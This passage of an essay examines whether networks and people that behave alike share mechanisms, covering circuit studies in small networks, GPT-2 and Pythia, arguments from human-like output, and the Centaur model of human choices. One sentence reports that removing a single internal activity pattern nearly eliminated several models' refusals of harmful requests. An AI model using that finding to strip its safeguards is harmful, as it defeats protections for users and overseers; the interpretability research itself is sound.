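- When the researchers left only one circle, the network with fixed attention failed completely on numbers at certain distances from each other. The other network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

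The first test used only the two networks' outputs. The networks were weakly equivalent on their answers alone, but not on their answers and scores together.

Gradually changing the strength of attention produced a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other, with some networks apparently using a mixture. Only about a third of the one-layer networks represented the numbers as circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that even for the Pizza method, Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the angle-doubling step only by checking its output for every input, which did not show how the network computed it.

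Later researchers have questioned whether the two methods differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. They analysed all the units that used the same circle as a group, rather than one at a time. Early in the computation, both networks had the arrangement of midpoints that the Pizza method predicts. They also compared 703 trained networks and found the two designs almost indistinguishable in this respect. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

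McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that both are versions of one more abstract method. This method resembles an old result about remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would leave several candidates. Similarly, each circle in a network favours a group of likely answers, and the right answer is the one that all the circles favour.

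This disagreement is partly about how finely to describe the computation, since two networks may narrow down the answer in the same general way but do the arithmetic on each circle differently. It is also partly about facts, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that the networks add angles as the Clock method requires. The differences Zhong's team measured were real, but they may be differences of degree within a single method.

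### Twins with different wiring

Two networks built by hand avoid this dispute, because their designers know how each one works. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks, each with four units that can be on or off. In the recurrent network, signals can loop back, and each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. In the feed-forward network, signals travel only one way, and each unit after the first copies the one before it. All the units make random errors. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the feed-forward network.

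In the recurrent network, the input passes to units 2, 3 and 4, and unit 1 then receives the states of all three. Each of those three units has also received the earlier states of the other two, so each earlier state is counted twice. Counting a state twice cannot change whether the total is odd or even, so without errors the output would equal the input, as it would in the chain. He and colleagues set the error rates so that the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both networks, so no number of trials of this kind can tell the networks apart.

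The networks differ in integrated information, which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. Integrated information is the amount of influence over its own past and next states that a system would lose if it were cut in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits, while the chain has none because separating its first unit from the rest causes no such loss. The two networks are organised differently whether or not the theory is correct.

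Recording a single interior unit distinguishes the two networks, because unit 2 depends only on unit 1 in the chain but on units 1, 3 and 4 in the recurrent network. Recording one interior unit per trial gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

He and colleagues prove that, for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network that matches its output at that delay only. Moore's boxes are a more extreme case. Their lamps stay off whatever the experimenter does, so no sequence of inputs could reveal a difference between them.

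### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Trained networks may differ in a similar way without anyone designing them to. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read strings of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of each network's six hidden units that carried the odd-or-even information.

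He and colleagues looked for the units that carried the count by transplanting activity. Suppose the network has read 110, which has an even number of ones. The researchers replace the activity of some units with the activity they would have had after 100, which has an odd number of ones. The network then reads 010. The full string, 110010, has three ones, so the unaltered network answers "odd". If the altered network answers "even", as it would for 100010, the altered units were carrying the count. The researchers tried every set of units and called a set sufficient if the transplant worked more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

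These networks may all follow the same steps, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even and switching at each 1, but spread the information over different numbers of units. The result is strong evidence that their internal organisation differs, but weaker evidence that their algorithms do. The number of units in the smallest set also depends on the 90% threshold. As one network trained, its smallest set fell from four units to three, although it was 100% accurate just before and just after the change.

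The same method works on language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text. He and colleagues used six versions of GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Another group had trained five of them in the same way from different random starting connection strengths. The models had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to", where the right answer is Anna. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. The researchers transplanted the activity of these heads from a sentence in which Anna sent the letter.

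All six models were about 99% accurate or better. At the 90% threshold, OpenAI's version needed three of its 144 heads and each of the other five needed two. At 95%, three of those five needed two heads and two needed three. Random starting strengths can therefore affect the size of the circuit, but the difference among the five was only one head and appeared only at the stricter threshold. The best pair in each of the five had one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10.

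### What it costs to establish a mechanism

He and colleagues also calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, such as the claim that two heads are enough. An experiment has to rule out every mechanism for which the claim is false. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results would look most like those of the real mechanism. The average evidence that one trial gives against this closest rival is what He and colleagues call the "information distance". If D is this distance and α the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, the experiment needs on average at least

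ln(1/α) / D

trials. With a 5% risk, the top line is about 3. If each trial provides 0.1 units of evidence, the experiment needs at least 30 trials, and if each provides 0.01, it needs at least 300. For the recurrent network and its twin, trials that use only the input and output at the chosen delay provide none, so no number is enough.

Confirming a claim takes far more interventions when the true success rate is close to the threshold. In one of the five GPT-2 models, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and confirming that two heads were enough to pass 90% typically took 391 interventions. In another, the best pair succeeded 90.5% of the time, and confirming the same claim took about 73,000. Estimating success rates from 100 sentences takes less computation but is riskier. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method produced a false positive 38% of the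 time.

A researcher can show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that works, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair. This took He and colleagues between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions in the larger models where they tried it. For seven models, including these, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers recorded their claims and predicted how much testing each would need before they began, though they published nothing in advance. They established 220 of the 223 claims, and the amount of testing fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones needed exactly three.

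The audits also found similarities. In the five models that refused most of the harmful requests, refusal depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Removing this pattern cut their refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding such a pattern made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests.

### Several circuits or several mechanisms

A single network may contain more than one circuit that can do the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom with all other connections switched off. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both got every test sentence right. Twenty such circuits had 11 connections in common.

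Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of only three connections that got 86.7% of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three from the whole model left its accuracy above 99%. They concluded that a language model has several mechanisms for such a task, active side by side, rather than a single one. However, removing any two of the three cut accuracy to about 31%, so these connections seem to matter far more than most.

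In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections may still do the same computation. They studied five language models from the Pythia family on a copying task. Each input contained five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to supply the sixth. The researchers searched for circuits separately with common and rare words and found 75 in total. Circuits for rare words were larger and used different connections, which might suggest that the models copied rare words differently from common ones.

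Further tests did not support this. Connections found with only one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared were enough to produce at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activity transplanted between common and rare words worked equally well. Repeating the search with new words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

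The tests can detect real differences. In small networks trained to either copy a word or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue, they showed that the networks used different parts for the two rules. But the tests could have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, and they did not cover finer details, such as separate signals within one component.

Counting the circuits that can do a task does not show how many different computations a network uses. Suppose ten clerks in an office all add up the same bills in the same way, and any three of them could handle the work. An inspector could list 120 sufficient teams of three, many with no member in common, although the office has only one method. The list would be just as long if half the clerks counted on their fingers and the others added in columns.

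Chen and colleagues showed that GPT-2 contains many circuits that are each sufficient for a task, but not that these circuits work differently. Makou and colleagues came closer to testing the computations, because they transplanted internal activity as well as checking answers. Their conclusion is more convincing for copying than for the sentences about Anna and Tom, which they did not study. Both groups included Jingcheng Niu, and they agree that a circuit found by one search should not be called the mechanism for a task.

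### How often mechanisms differ

None of these studies measures how often equally accurate networks use different mechanisms. The researchers chose narrow tasks with short answers because those are the ones where they can define and test a circuit. Several of the clearest differences come from tiny networks, or from a pair of networks built to differ. Large models have room for more alternative methods, but they also have to do many things at once, which may favour one method that serves several purposes.

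*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an example of such reuse. Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion adjustable strengths, which represents months, weekdays and hours on separate circles. The model used the same 28 units for ordinary sums as for working out which month comes six months after August, rather than adding on each circle separately as the small networks did.

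All these comparisons are between networks, or between parts of one network. The five GPT-2 models had the same design and training text and differed only in their random starting connection strengths. A person and a language model differ in their material, their history and the way they learn, so their mechanisms could diverge in more ways. But flies and mice separately evolved much the same method of detecting motion, and we cannot infer from a difference between two networks whether a network and a person have also arrived at the same method.

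## The inference from human-like output to a human-like mechanism

When a machine behaves like a person, many people conclude that it works like one. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine produces behaviour B.
2. In people, B comes from process P.
3. Like effects have like causes.
4. So the machine probably has P.

For example, a neural network may label photographs of animals about as accurately as people do. People recognise animals mainly by their shape, so the network probably does too. This conclusion is only about what is probable, so a single counterexample, such as two networks that add by different methods, does not refute it. But any of the premises may be false in a particular case.

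### Whether the behaviour is the same

A machine can match people's accuracy without behaving as they do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) calls a system human-level if it is at least as accurate as people, and human-like if, for example, it makes the mistakes they make and is unsure when they are unsure. A calculator is far above human level at multiplication, but it is not human-like because it doesn't make human mistakes such as forgetting to carry. Neural networks had reached human level at labelling photographs by 2017. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that 29 of the 38 teams in the last round of a well-known contest that year were more than 95% accurate, which matched or beat people on the same pictures.

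In 2019 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues altered photographs so that shape and texture disagreed, for instance by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two animals, they chose the one with the matching shape 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ordinary photographs did so only 22% of the time. In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so either cue leads to the right label. The gap between people and networks can shrink, since a much larger network described in 2023 chose by shape 87% of the time.

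Bowers and colleagues argue that the usual way of comparing networks with human vision hides such differences. Researchers show a network many varied pictures and calculate how well it predicts people's answers or brain recordings. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, combines several datasets of this kind. One came from a later study by Geirhos's group, which had presented objects in different ways, such as photographs and line drawings, to find out what the networks relied on. Brain-Score averaged the results over all these conditions. If one network predicted people's answers with a score of 0.9 for photographs and 0.3 for drawings, and another scored 0.6 for both, they would have the same average, although only the first does badly when colour and texture are missing.

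Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, which change one feature of the pictures at a time. They report that networks account for almost none of psychologists' findings from such experiments. Supporters of Brain-Score replied that the critics had produced no better model. That is a reason to keep using the networks for now, but the best available model may still work very differently from vision itself.

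### Whether the human process is known

The second premise assumes that psychologists know how people produce the behaviour. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object that researchers do not yet know or agree on the brain's mechanisms, and that finding them is the purpose of the research. For example, psychologists still disagree about whether warnings and shocks produce fear through one process or two. If a machine responded just as people do in those experiments, nobody could say which account applied to it.

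People may also produce the same behaviour through different processes. A machine that adds correctly might use the same method as a child who counts up from one of the numbers, but a different method from a child who adds column by column, so calling its mechanism "human-like" is incomplete unless we say which people it resembles.

If P is described vaguely enough, the premise is safe, but the conclusion is not very informative. Guest and Martin consider the claim that networks and brains both transform their inputs non-linearly, meaning that the output is not simply proportional to the inputs. This is true of everything the brain does, so it does not explain how the brain recognises a cat.

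### Whether like effects have like causes

Isaac Newton adopted a version of the third premise as a rule of reasoning in his *Principia*, writing that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. His examples included stones falling in Europe and in America, and the light of a kitchen fire and of the sun. The rule works for the stones but fails for the fire and the sun, because wood burns by combining with oxygen, while the sun gets its energy from the fusion of hydrogen. Still, both give off light because they are hot, so their immediate causes are alike.

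The premise is more reliable when we apply it to other people. If a neighbour touches a hot pan, shouts and pulls her hand away, we assume she is in pain, and common descent gives us a good reason to think her nervous system works like ours. A language model does not share that descent, so the premise needs other support when we apply it to one.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe the "ascription fallacy" of treating human-level performance as proof of a human-like mechanism, and then using theories of human behaviour to explain the machine's output. They credit the idea to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), who argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people and language models reach similar judgements in very different ways. Da Pelo and colleagues mainly target Centaur, a language model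 that other researchers trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Because the training aimed for close agreement with people, that agreement is unsurprising whatever mechanism the model learned.

Da Pelo and colleagues compare such systems with an aeroplane, which they say flies by entirely different mechanisms from a bird. But the wings of both produce lift by pushing air downwards, and a gliding albatross stays up in much the same way as a glider. The comparison illustrates that the same result doesn't establish the same mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the mechanisms differ in every respect. Nor does identifying the ascription fallacy show that language models work differently from people, since that would require evidence about how both work.

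They do accept that similarity comes in degrees, and that a model can match a mind only in its outputs or also, to some extent, in its internal organisation. A perfect match would be useless as a model. In 1945 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked that the best model of a cat would be another cat, ideally the same one. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore grade systems on how well their performance matches people's, how many tasks they can do, and how closely their structure follows the human one.

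Guest and Martin find a common argument in research on networks and brains: if a network's answers or activity correlate with people's, the network does what people do; they do correlate; therefore, the network does what people do. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes the first premise about anything as complex as a brain. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a network does what people do, its data will correlate with theirs. But inferring from the correlation that the network does what people do is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when a pipe may have burst.

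Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that look identical, one clockwork and the other digital. Both show the time, but someone who studies the gears of one will not learn how the other's chip works.

They also accuse researchers of treating successes and failures differently. Researchers can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing the image in ways that people can't see. Few conclude from this that the network does not see as people do, and many say instead that it needs different training or an extra component.

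Science depends on reasoning from effects to their probable causes. A wet street is some evidence of rain, and better evidence if pipes rarely burst. Guest and Martin accept that a cautious word such as "may" can turn the fallacy of affirming the consequent into a claim about probability, as long as the researcher makes the reasoning clear.

For some purposes, the mechanism does not matter. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which describe and predict something, and explanatory models, which identify the parts and activities that produce it. A tide table compiled from old records predicts high water without mentioning the moon. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, finds a similar division among researchers who discuss replacing human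 participants with language models. Some accept a simulation if its answers reliably match people's, while others also want to know how the model produced them. Reliable answers may be enough for a company forecasting a survey result, but a psychologist studying why people answer as they do also needs to know how the model produced its answers.

### How much a match is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a match should change our minds. The figures are only illustrative. Let H be the hypothesis that a machine has process P, and suppose that before seeing its behaviour we give H a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that a machine with P has a 90% chance of producing behaviour B, and one without it has a 10% chance. Then

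P(H | B) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Of 100 such machines, 20 have P, and 18 of those produce B. Of the 80 without P, 8 produce B, so 18 of the 26 machines that produce B have P. But if B is 80% likely without P, then 64 of the 80 machines without P produce it, and only 18 of the 82 machines that produce B, or 22%, have P.

| Chance of B without P | Probability of P if the machine produces B | Probability of P if it does not |
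|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Training on human text can make a model much more likely to show a behaviour without the process that produces it in people. People often write that they are starving by noon if they skip breakfast because they get hungry, but a language model can complete that sentence without getting hungry, because many people have written something similar. This is extrapolation from training text, in which a model gives the answer that human writing makes likely, whether or not it has the process that the answer suggests. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans could give correct answers without doing arithmetic when the questioner knew them, because he responded to the questioner's unintentional cues.

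However, some of a language model's outputs are stronger evidence about its mechanism than others. A model that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers must be calculating, since it could not have memorised the answers. A familiar remark about breakfast is much weaker evidence than a correct answer to a new problem, because the model could have memorised it. A human-like process may also be a good way to predict what people will write, which would make training more likely to produce one.

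The last column of the table supports Guest and Martin's complaint about failures. If B is 80% likely without P, a success raises the probability of P only from 0.20 to 0.22, while a failure lowers it to 0.11. Anyone who counts a success as evidence for a shared process has to count a failure as evidence against it, and here the failure is the stronger evidence.

Because people tend to attribute thought too readily, some scientists recommend a stricter rule. As Rushing (2024) explains it in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, a machine's behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capacity only if the machine also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. Without that feature, the behaviour should not change our confidence in the capacity. In the calculation, B would then be exactly as likely without P as with it, so the probability would stay at 0.2. This is a reasonable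 approximation for the remark about breakfast, but it is too strict as a general rule. If a machine adds long numbers correctly, we have evidence that it can calculate, even if we know nothing about its design.

Statisticians who prefer to avoid prior probabilities can reach a similar conclusion. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states that data are poor evidence for a claim if the method had practically no chance of revealing the claim's flaws. Testing a network on ordinary photographs could not have revealed that it relied on texture, so its success was poor evidence that it recognised shapes.

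### Why hard tasks may produce similar mechanisms

The inference is stronger when few mechanisms can produce the behaviour. A program can tell a black circle from a black square by looking for corners, by measuring width at different heights or, if the sizes are fixed, by counting dark dots. Few such shortcuts would let it recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. If every system that can do task A can also do task B, but not the reverse, then A is harder and fewer systems can do it. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins called this relation between difficulty and the range of solutions the "contravariance principle". They argued that two systems that succeed at a hard task are more likely to work alike. This would help explain why flies and mice detect motion in much the same way.

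Harder tasks have fewer solutions almost by definition, but the remaining solutions need not resemble each other. For example, one machine can add long numbers in decimal columns and another in binary. Researchers therefore have to test, for each task, whether it leads people and machines to similar mechanisms.

Evidence from vision gives this inference some support. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews 15 years of research on artificial neural networks that learned a task such as recognising objects. Researchers tested whether weighted sums of a network's units could predict the responses of real neurons or small regions of the brain. In vision, hearing and language, networks that did better at their tasks generally predicted brain activity better. Early layers of the vision networks best matched early visual areas, and later layers best matched later ones. Early layers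 also developed units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex do, although nobody had designed them to.

The comparison is more informative when researchers understand the mechanism on both sides. One example is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of where it is by adding up its movements. A fly's brain contains a ring of cells that represent different directions, and a bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) say in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that artificial networks trained on path integration learn the same kind of mechanism. They argue that few good algorithms are possible given the task and a few biological limits, such as the need to save energy and neurons' inability to fire at a negative rate.

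They illustrate this with a small network that has to sort four points into two classes. Seen from above, the points are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners belong together, so no straight line can separate the classes. But one class also lies slightly higher than the other. When the difference in height is large, the network learns to sort by height, using two units. When the difference is small, it learns to recognise each point separately, using four units. The network sorts the points correctly either way. Whittington and Dorrell calculated that a network that minimised its energy use would switch methods in the same way. Researchers who know the details of a task and the resources needed to solve it may therefore be able to predict the mechanism, even when they could not infer it from the answers alone. But Whittington and Dorrell describe their general thesis as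 "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

Yamins and Nayebi have tried to prove that some networks must converge. They distinguish a loose match between layers of two networks, where weighted sums of one layer's units reproduce the other layer's activity, from a strict match, where the units correspond one to one. Their first theorem is that if the networks match loosely at two successive layers, every unit in the earlier layer whose threshold matters to the task must have a counterpart in the other network.

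In one common design, a unit outputs nothing until its input passes a threshold, and then its output rises steadily. A graph of its response therefore has a kink at the threshold, and a loose match at the next layer is possible only if the kinks in both networks fall in the same places. If a layer has 100 units, and no network of the same design could do the task with fewer than 80 units whose thresholds matter, then at least 80% of the layer's units must have a counterpart in the other network.

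According to a second theorem, if two networks without redundant units match loosely at the last layer compared, the match extends back through the earlier layers, except in vanishingly rare cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task.

They leave open whether real brains and networks are minimal in this sense. GPT-2 does not appear to be, because it contains many different circuits that can complete the same sentences. The second theorem also requires the activity in the last layer to match, not just the answers. The Clock and Pizza networks always chose the same answer but gave the possible answers different scores, so they may not meet this condition.

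Some evidence for convergence comes from comparing artificial networks with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks are converging on the same way of representing the world. For each picture in a set, they listed the other pictures that a network represented most similarly to it, then measured how much two networks' lists overlapped. Among 78 vision networks, those that succeeded at more tasks resembled one another more. Better language models, given captions instead of pictures, also overlapped more with vision networks. But the overlap between vision and language reached only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

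Later tests gave mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a program that translated one text model's internal codes into another's without any examples of matching pairs. This would be very difficult if the two models arranged their codes in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity increase just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of codes disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items close to each other.

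Convergence among networks is weaker evidence about people. Networks all learn from photographs and text that people produced, so they may resemble one another because their training material is similar. Even if a network and a person represented animals in the same way, they might use different processes to decide which animal they were looking at.

Direct comparisons with brains also have limits. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested how well nine networks of different designs could predict activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, while people looked at 62 pictures. All nine predicted it well after training on a task and some fitting to the brain data. The networks may have converged on the brain's solution, or the measure may have been too coarse to separate them. *Better artificial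 intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that as networks have matched or exceeded human accuracy, their resemblance to primate vision has stopped improving and has sometimes declined. This suggests that greater accuracy does not always leave less room for other mechanisms.

### The functionalist reply

Some philosophers think a machine can share a mental state with a person even if the two have little in common physically. The best-known form of this view is functionalism, which Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. For example, a belief that it is raining usually comes from seeing or hearing rain, and it leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. For functionalists, a machine with states related in this way would have the belief, whether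 it was made of neurons or silicon.

If functionalists are right, P can be a role that many different physical mechanisms fill, so more machines may have it. But the right behaviour is still not enough for a machine to have P. Da Pelo and colleagues criticise a radical form of functionalism that treats matching inputs and outputs as sufficient. Putnam's version also requires the right relations between inner states, which Block's lookup table lacks. A machine that says it is raining might have one state that affects both its weather reports and its advice about umbrellas, or it might have a separate stored reply for each. To find out which, a researcher would have to examine how the machine is organised, but not what it is made of.

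The reply is more convincing for some mental terms than for others. Most people would agree that anything with the right organisation can add numbers or search a list. The same claim about pain is more controversial. In 1978 Block imagined the population of China reproducing the organisation of a single brain by exchanging radio messages, and he doubted that the whole system would feel anything. A functionalist could answer that it would. Someone who shares Block's doubt can still accept the functionalist account of adding.

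### The opposite error

People can also be too quick to conclude that a machine cannot have a process like ours because it is made of silicon or was only trained to predict the next word. Different materials or histories can produce the same mechanism. Driesch's half embryos developed the normal organisation from an abnormal start, and a child can do the same column addition on paper or on an abacus.

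*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism with the opposite error, which de Waal calls "anthropodenial". Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call a related error "anthropocentric bias". In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), they point out that a student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the subject, while an anxious student who knows it well can fail. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people, but researchers who study language models almost always consider only the first.

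A model may fail a task because of the wording of a question or a limit on the length of its answer. Researchers may also give people instructions and practice but give the model neither. Andrew Lampinen examined a case in which language models had done worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had practised first. When he gave larger models a few examples, they did at least as well as the people had. This removes the earlier reason for thinking that the models lacked the ability, but it does not show that they parsed the sentences as people do.

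The objection that a language model is "just" predicting the next word has several problems. The blog post *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* notes that many models receive further training with other aims, and that a system can acquire one ability while learning to do something else. A low-level description of a system also does not rule out a higher-level explanation. Money consists of paper, metal and electronic records, but prices still help to explain what people buy. Similarly, GPT-2 and the much later GPT-5 both predict words, so word prediction alone cannot explain why only GPT-5 is a competent programmer.

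The same post argues that language models do differ from people, and that specific patterns of error are good evidence of this. For example, a model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name the mother's child. This failure suggests that the model stores facts differently from people, whereas the fact that it runs on silicon reveals little about how it stores them.

What a machine is made of and how it came about can still affect the prior probability that it has a human-like process. Suppose these considerations lower the prior in the earlier calculation from 0.2 to 0.05. Behaviour that is 90% likely with the process and 10% likely without it would still raise the probability to about 0.32. But if someone sets the prior at zero because the machine is not human, no behaviour can raise it.

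Some people reason in the other direction, from machines to themselves. *LLMorphism* (2026) defines the term in its title as the mistaken belief that human thought works like a language model. Someone who learns that a program writes fluent letters by predicting one word after another may conclude that she must write hers the same way. But the similarity between the letters is no better evidence that her mind works like the program than that the program works like her mind.

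## Language models that answer psychological tests as people do

When a language model takes a psychological test, it is especially hard to rule out that it is extrapolating from its training text, because that text includes many such tests and accounts of how people answer them. In the best-known case, researchers also trained a model on the recorded choices of tens of thousands of participants.

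### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, the model that Da Pelo and colleagues criticise. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. For one experiment, in which people learned which kinds of tree grew best in which garden, the text described each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they earned. They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of that total. They adjusted only the new parameters, so that the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

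The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training. Centaur typically gave these people's choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of task. (These are geometric means calculated from the paper's average log probabilities.) Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared.

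Centaur also did well in some situations missing from its training. In one game it had trained on, people choose between two spaceships and look for treasure on the planet where they land. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other one. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips and the player finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while someone who considers where the ships usually go will take the other one, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. When it played the game itself, some runs followed the first strategy, some the second and some a mixture, as people's choices do.

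Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur captures human behaviour across many domains and could help psychologists develop theories. They also suggested trying out experiments on it before running them with people. Musslick (2025) compares the potential of a reliable simulator of this kind to that of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins from their chemical sequences. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Binz and colleagues described Centaur in an early draft as the first true unified model of human cognition. In the published paper, they are more cautious and leave a unified theory as the next step.

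Two of the paper's results seem to bear on how Centaur works. In the study behind the first, volunteers tried to predict players' moves in simple games. They predicted people's moves well but struggled with a program's. Centaur showed the same difference, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the model must therefore have picked up on things that are important for human cognition. That may be true, but a model trained on people's choices would also predict people better if it had only learned which moves they tend to make.

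The second result is that weighted sums of Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people playing the two-planet game better than Llama's did. Centaur's advantage was barely detectable when people read sentences in the scanner. A match of this kind does not identify a mechanism, as Storrs and colleagues' nine vision networks showed.

### Where Centaur differs from people

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found behaviour that no person would show. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly remember about seven. Bowers said it could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond in a test of reaction time, which is too little time for a signal from the eye to reach the brain.

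The memory result arises because a person has to hold the digits in mind after they have gone, while a language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers. Both would probably repeat five digits correctly, so only longer lists reveal the difference. Other tasks on which Centaur matches people may hide a similar difference. In the two-planet game, a person has to remember which trips were rewarded, but Centaur receives a complete record of them, so it could use that record to make the same choice a person makes from memory.

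Centaur can also help to predict how long people hesitate before responding, although nothing in it corresponds to the hesitation. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur does not specify how long any mental process should take, and that its own speed depends on the hardware. Yet Binz and colleagues found that people tended to respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions of their choices were less certain. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 75% for models based on Llama's uncertainty.

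The comparison between Centaur and people is also less direct because participants often saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure, while Centaur received a written description. Orr and colleagues object that nobody has given people the written version. In one task, for example, participants have to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Someone who read about the signals at leisure might do this very differently from someone who had to stop a key press they had already started.

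Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur would explain nothing about cognition even if it passed such tests, because predicting behaviour does not explain it. Orr and colleagues add that such a model could learn almost any regular pattern. If it trained on data from imaginary people who remembered long lists better than short ones, it would probably learn to predict them too, whereas a serious theory of memory would rule out such people. Centaur's failure to predict artificial players' moves does not answer this objection, because it had not trained on those moves.

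An example in the original paper is the best reply to the charge that Centaur offers no theoretical insight. People had to choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the theory that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This theory fitted the choices better than the existing theories but worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the new theory did not. In these, people picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised theory, in which people weigh the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability together, fitted as well as Centaur.

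In this example, the researchers used Centaur to find a pattern left to explain, then explained it themselves. The revised theory describes a process people might follow, which further experiments can test. The theory can succeed even if Centaur doesn't make choices in the same way as people.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

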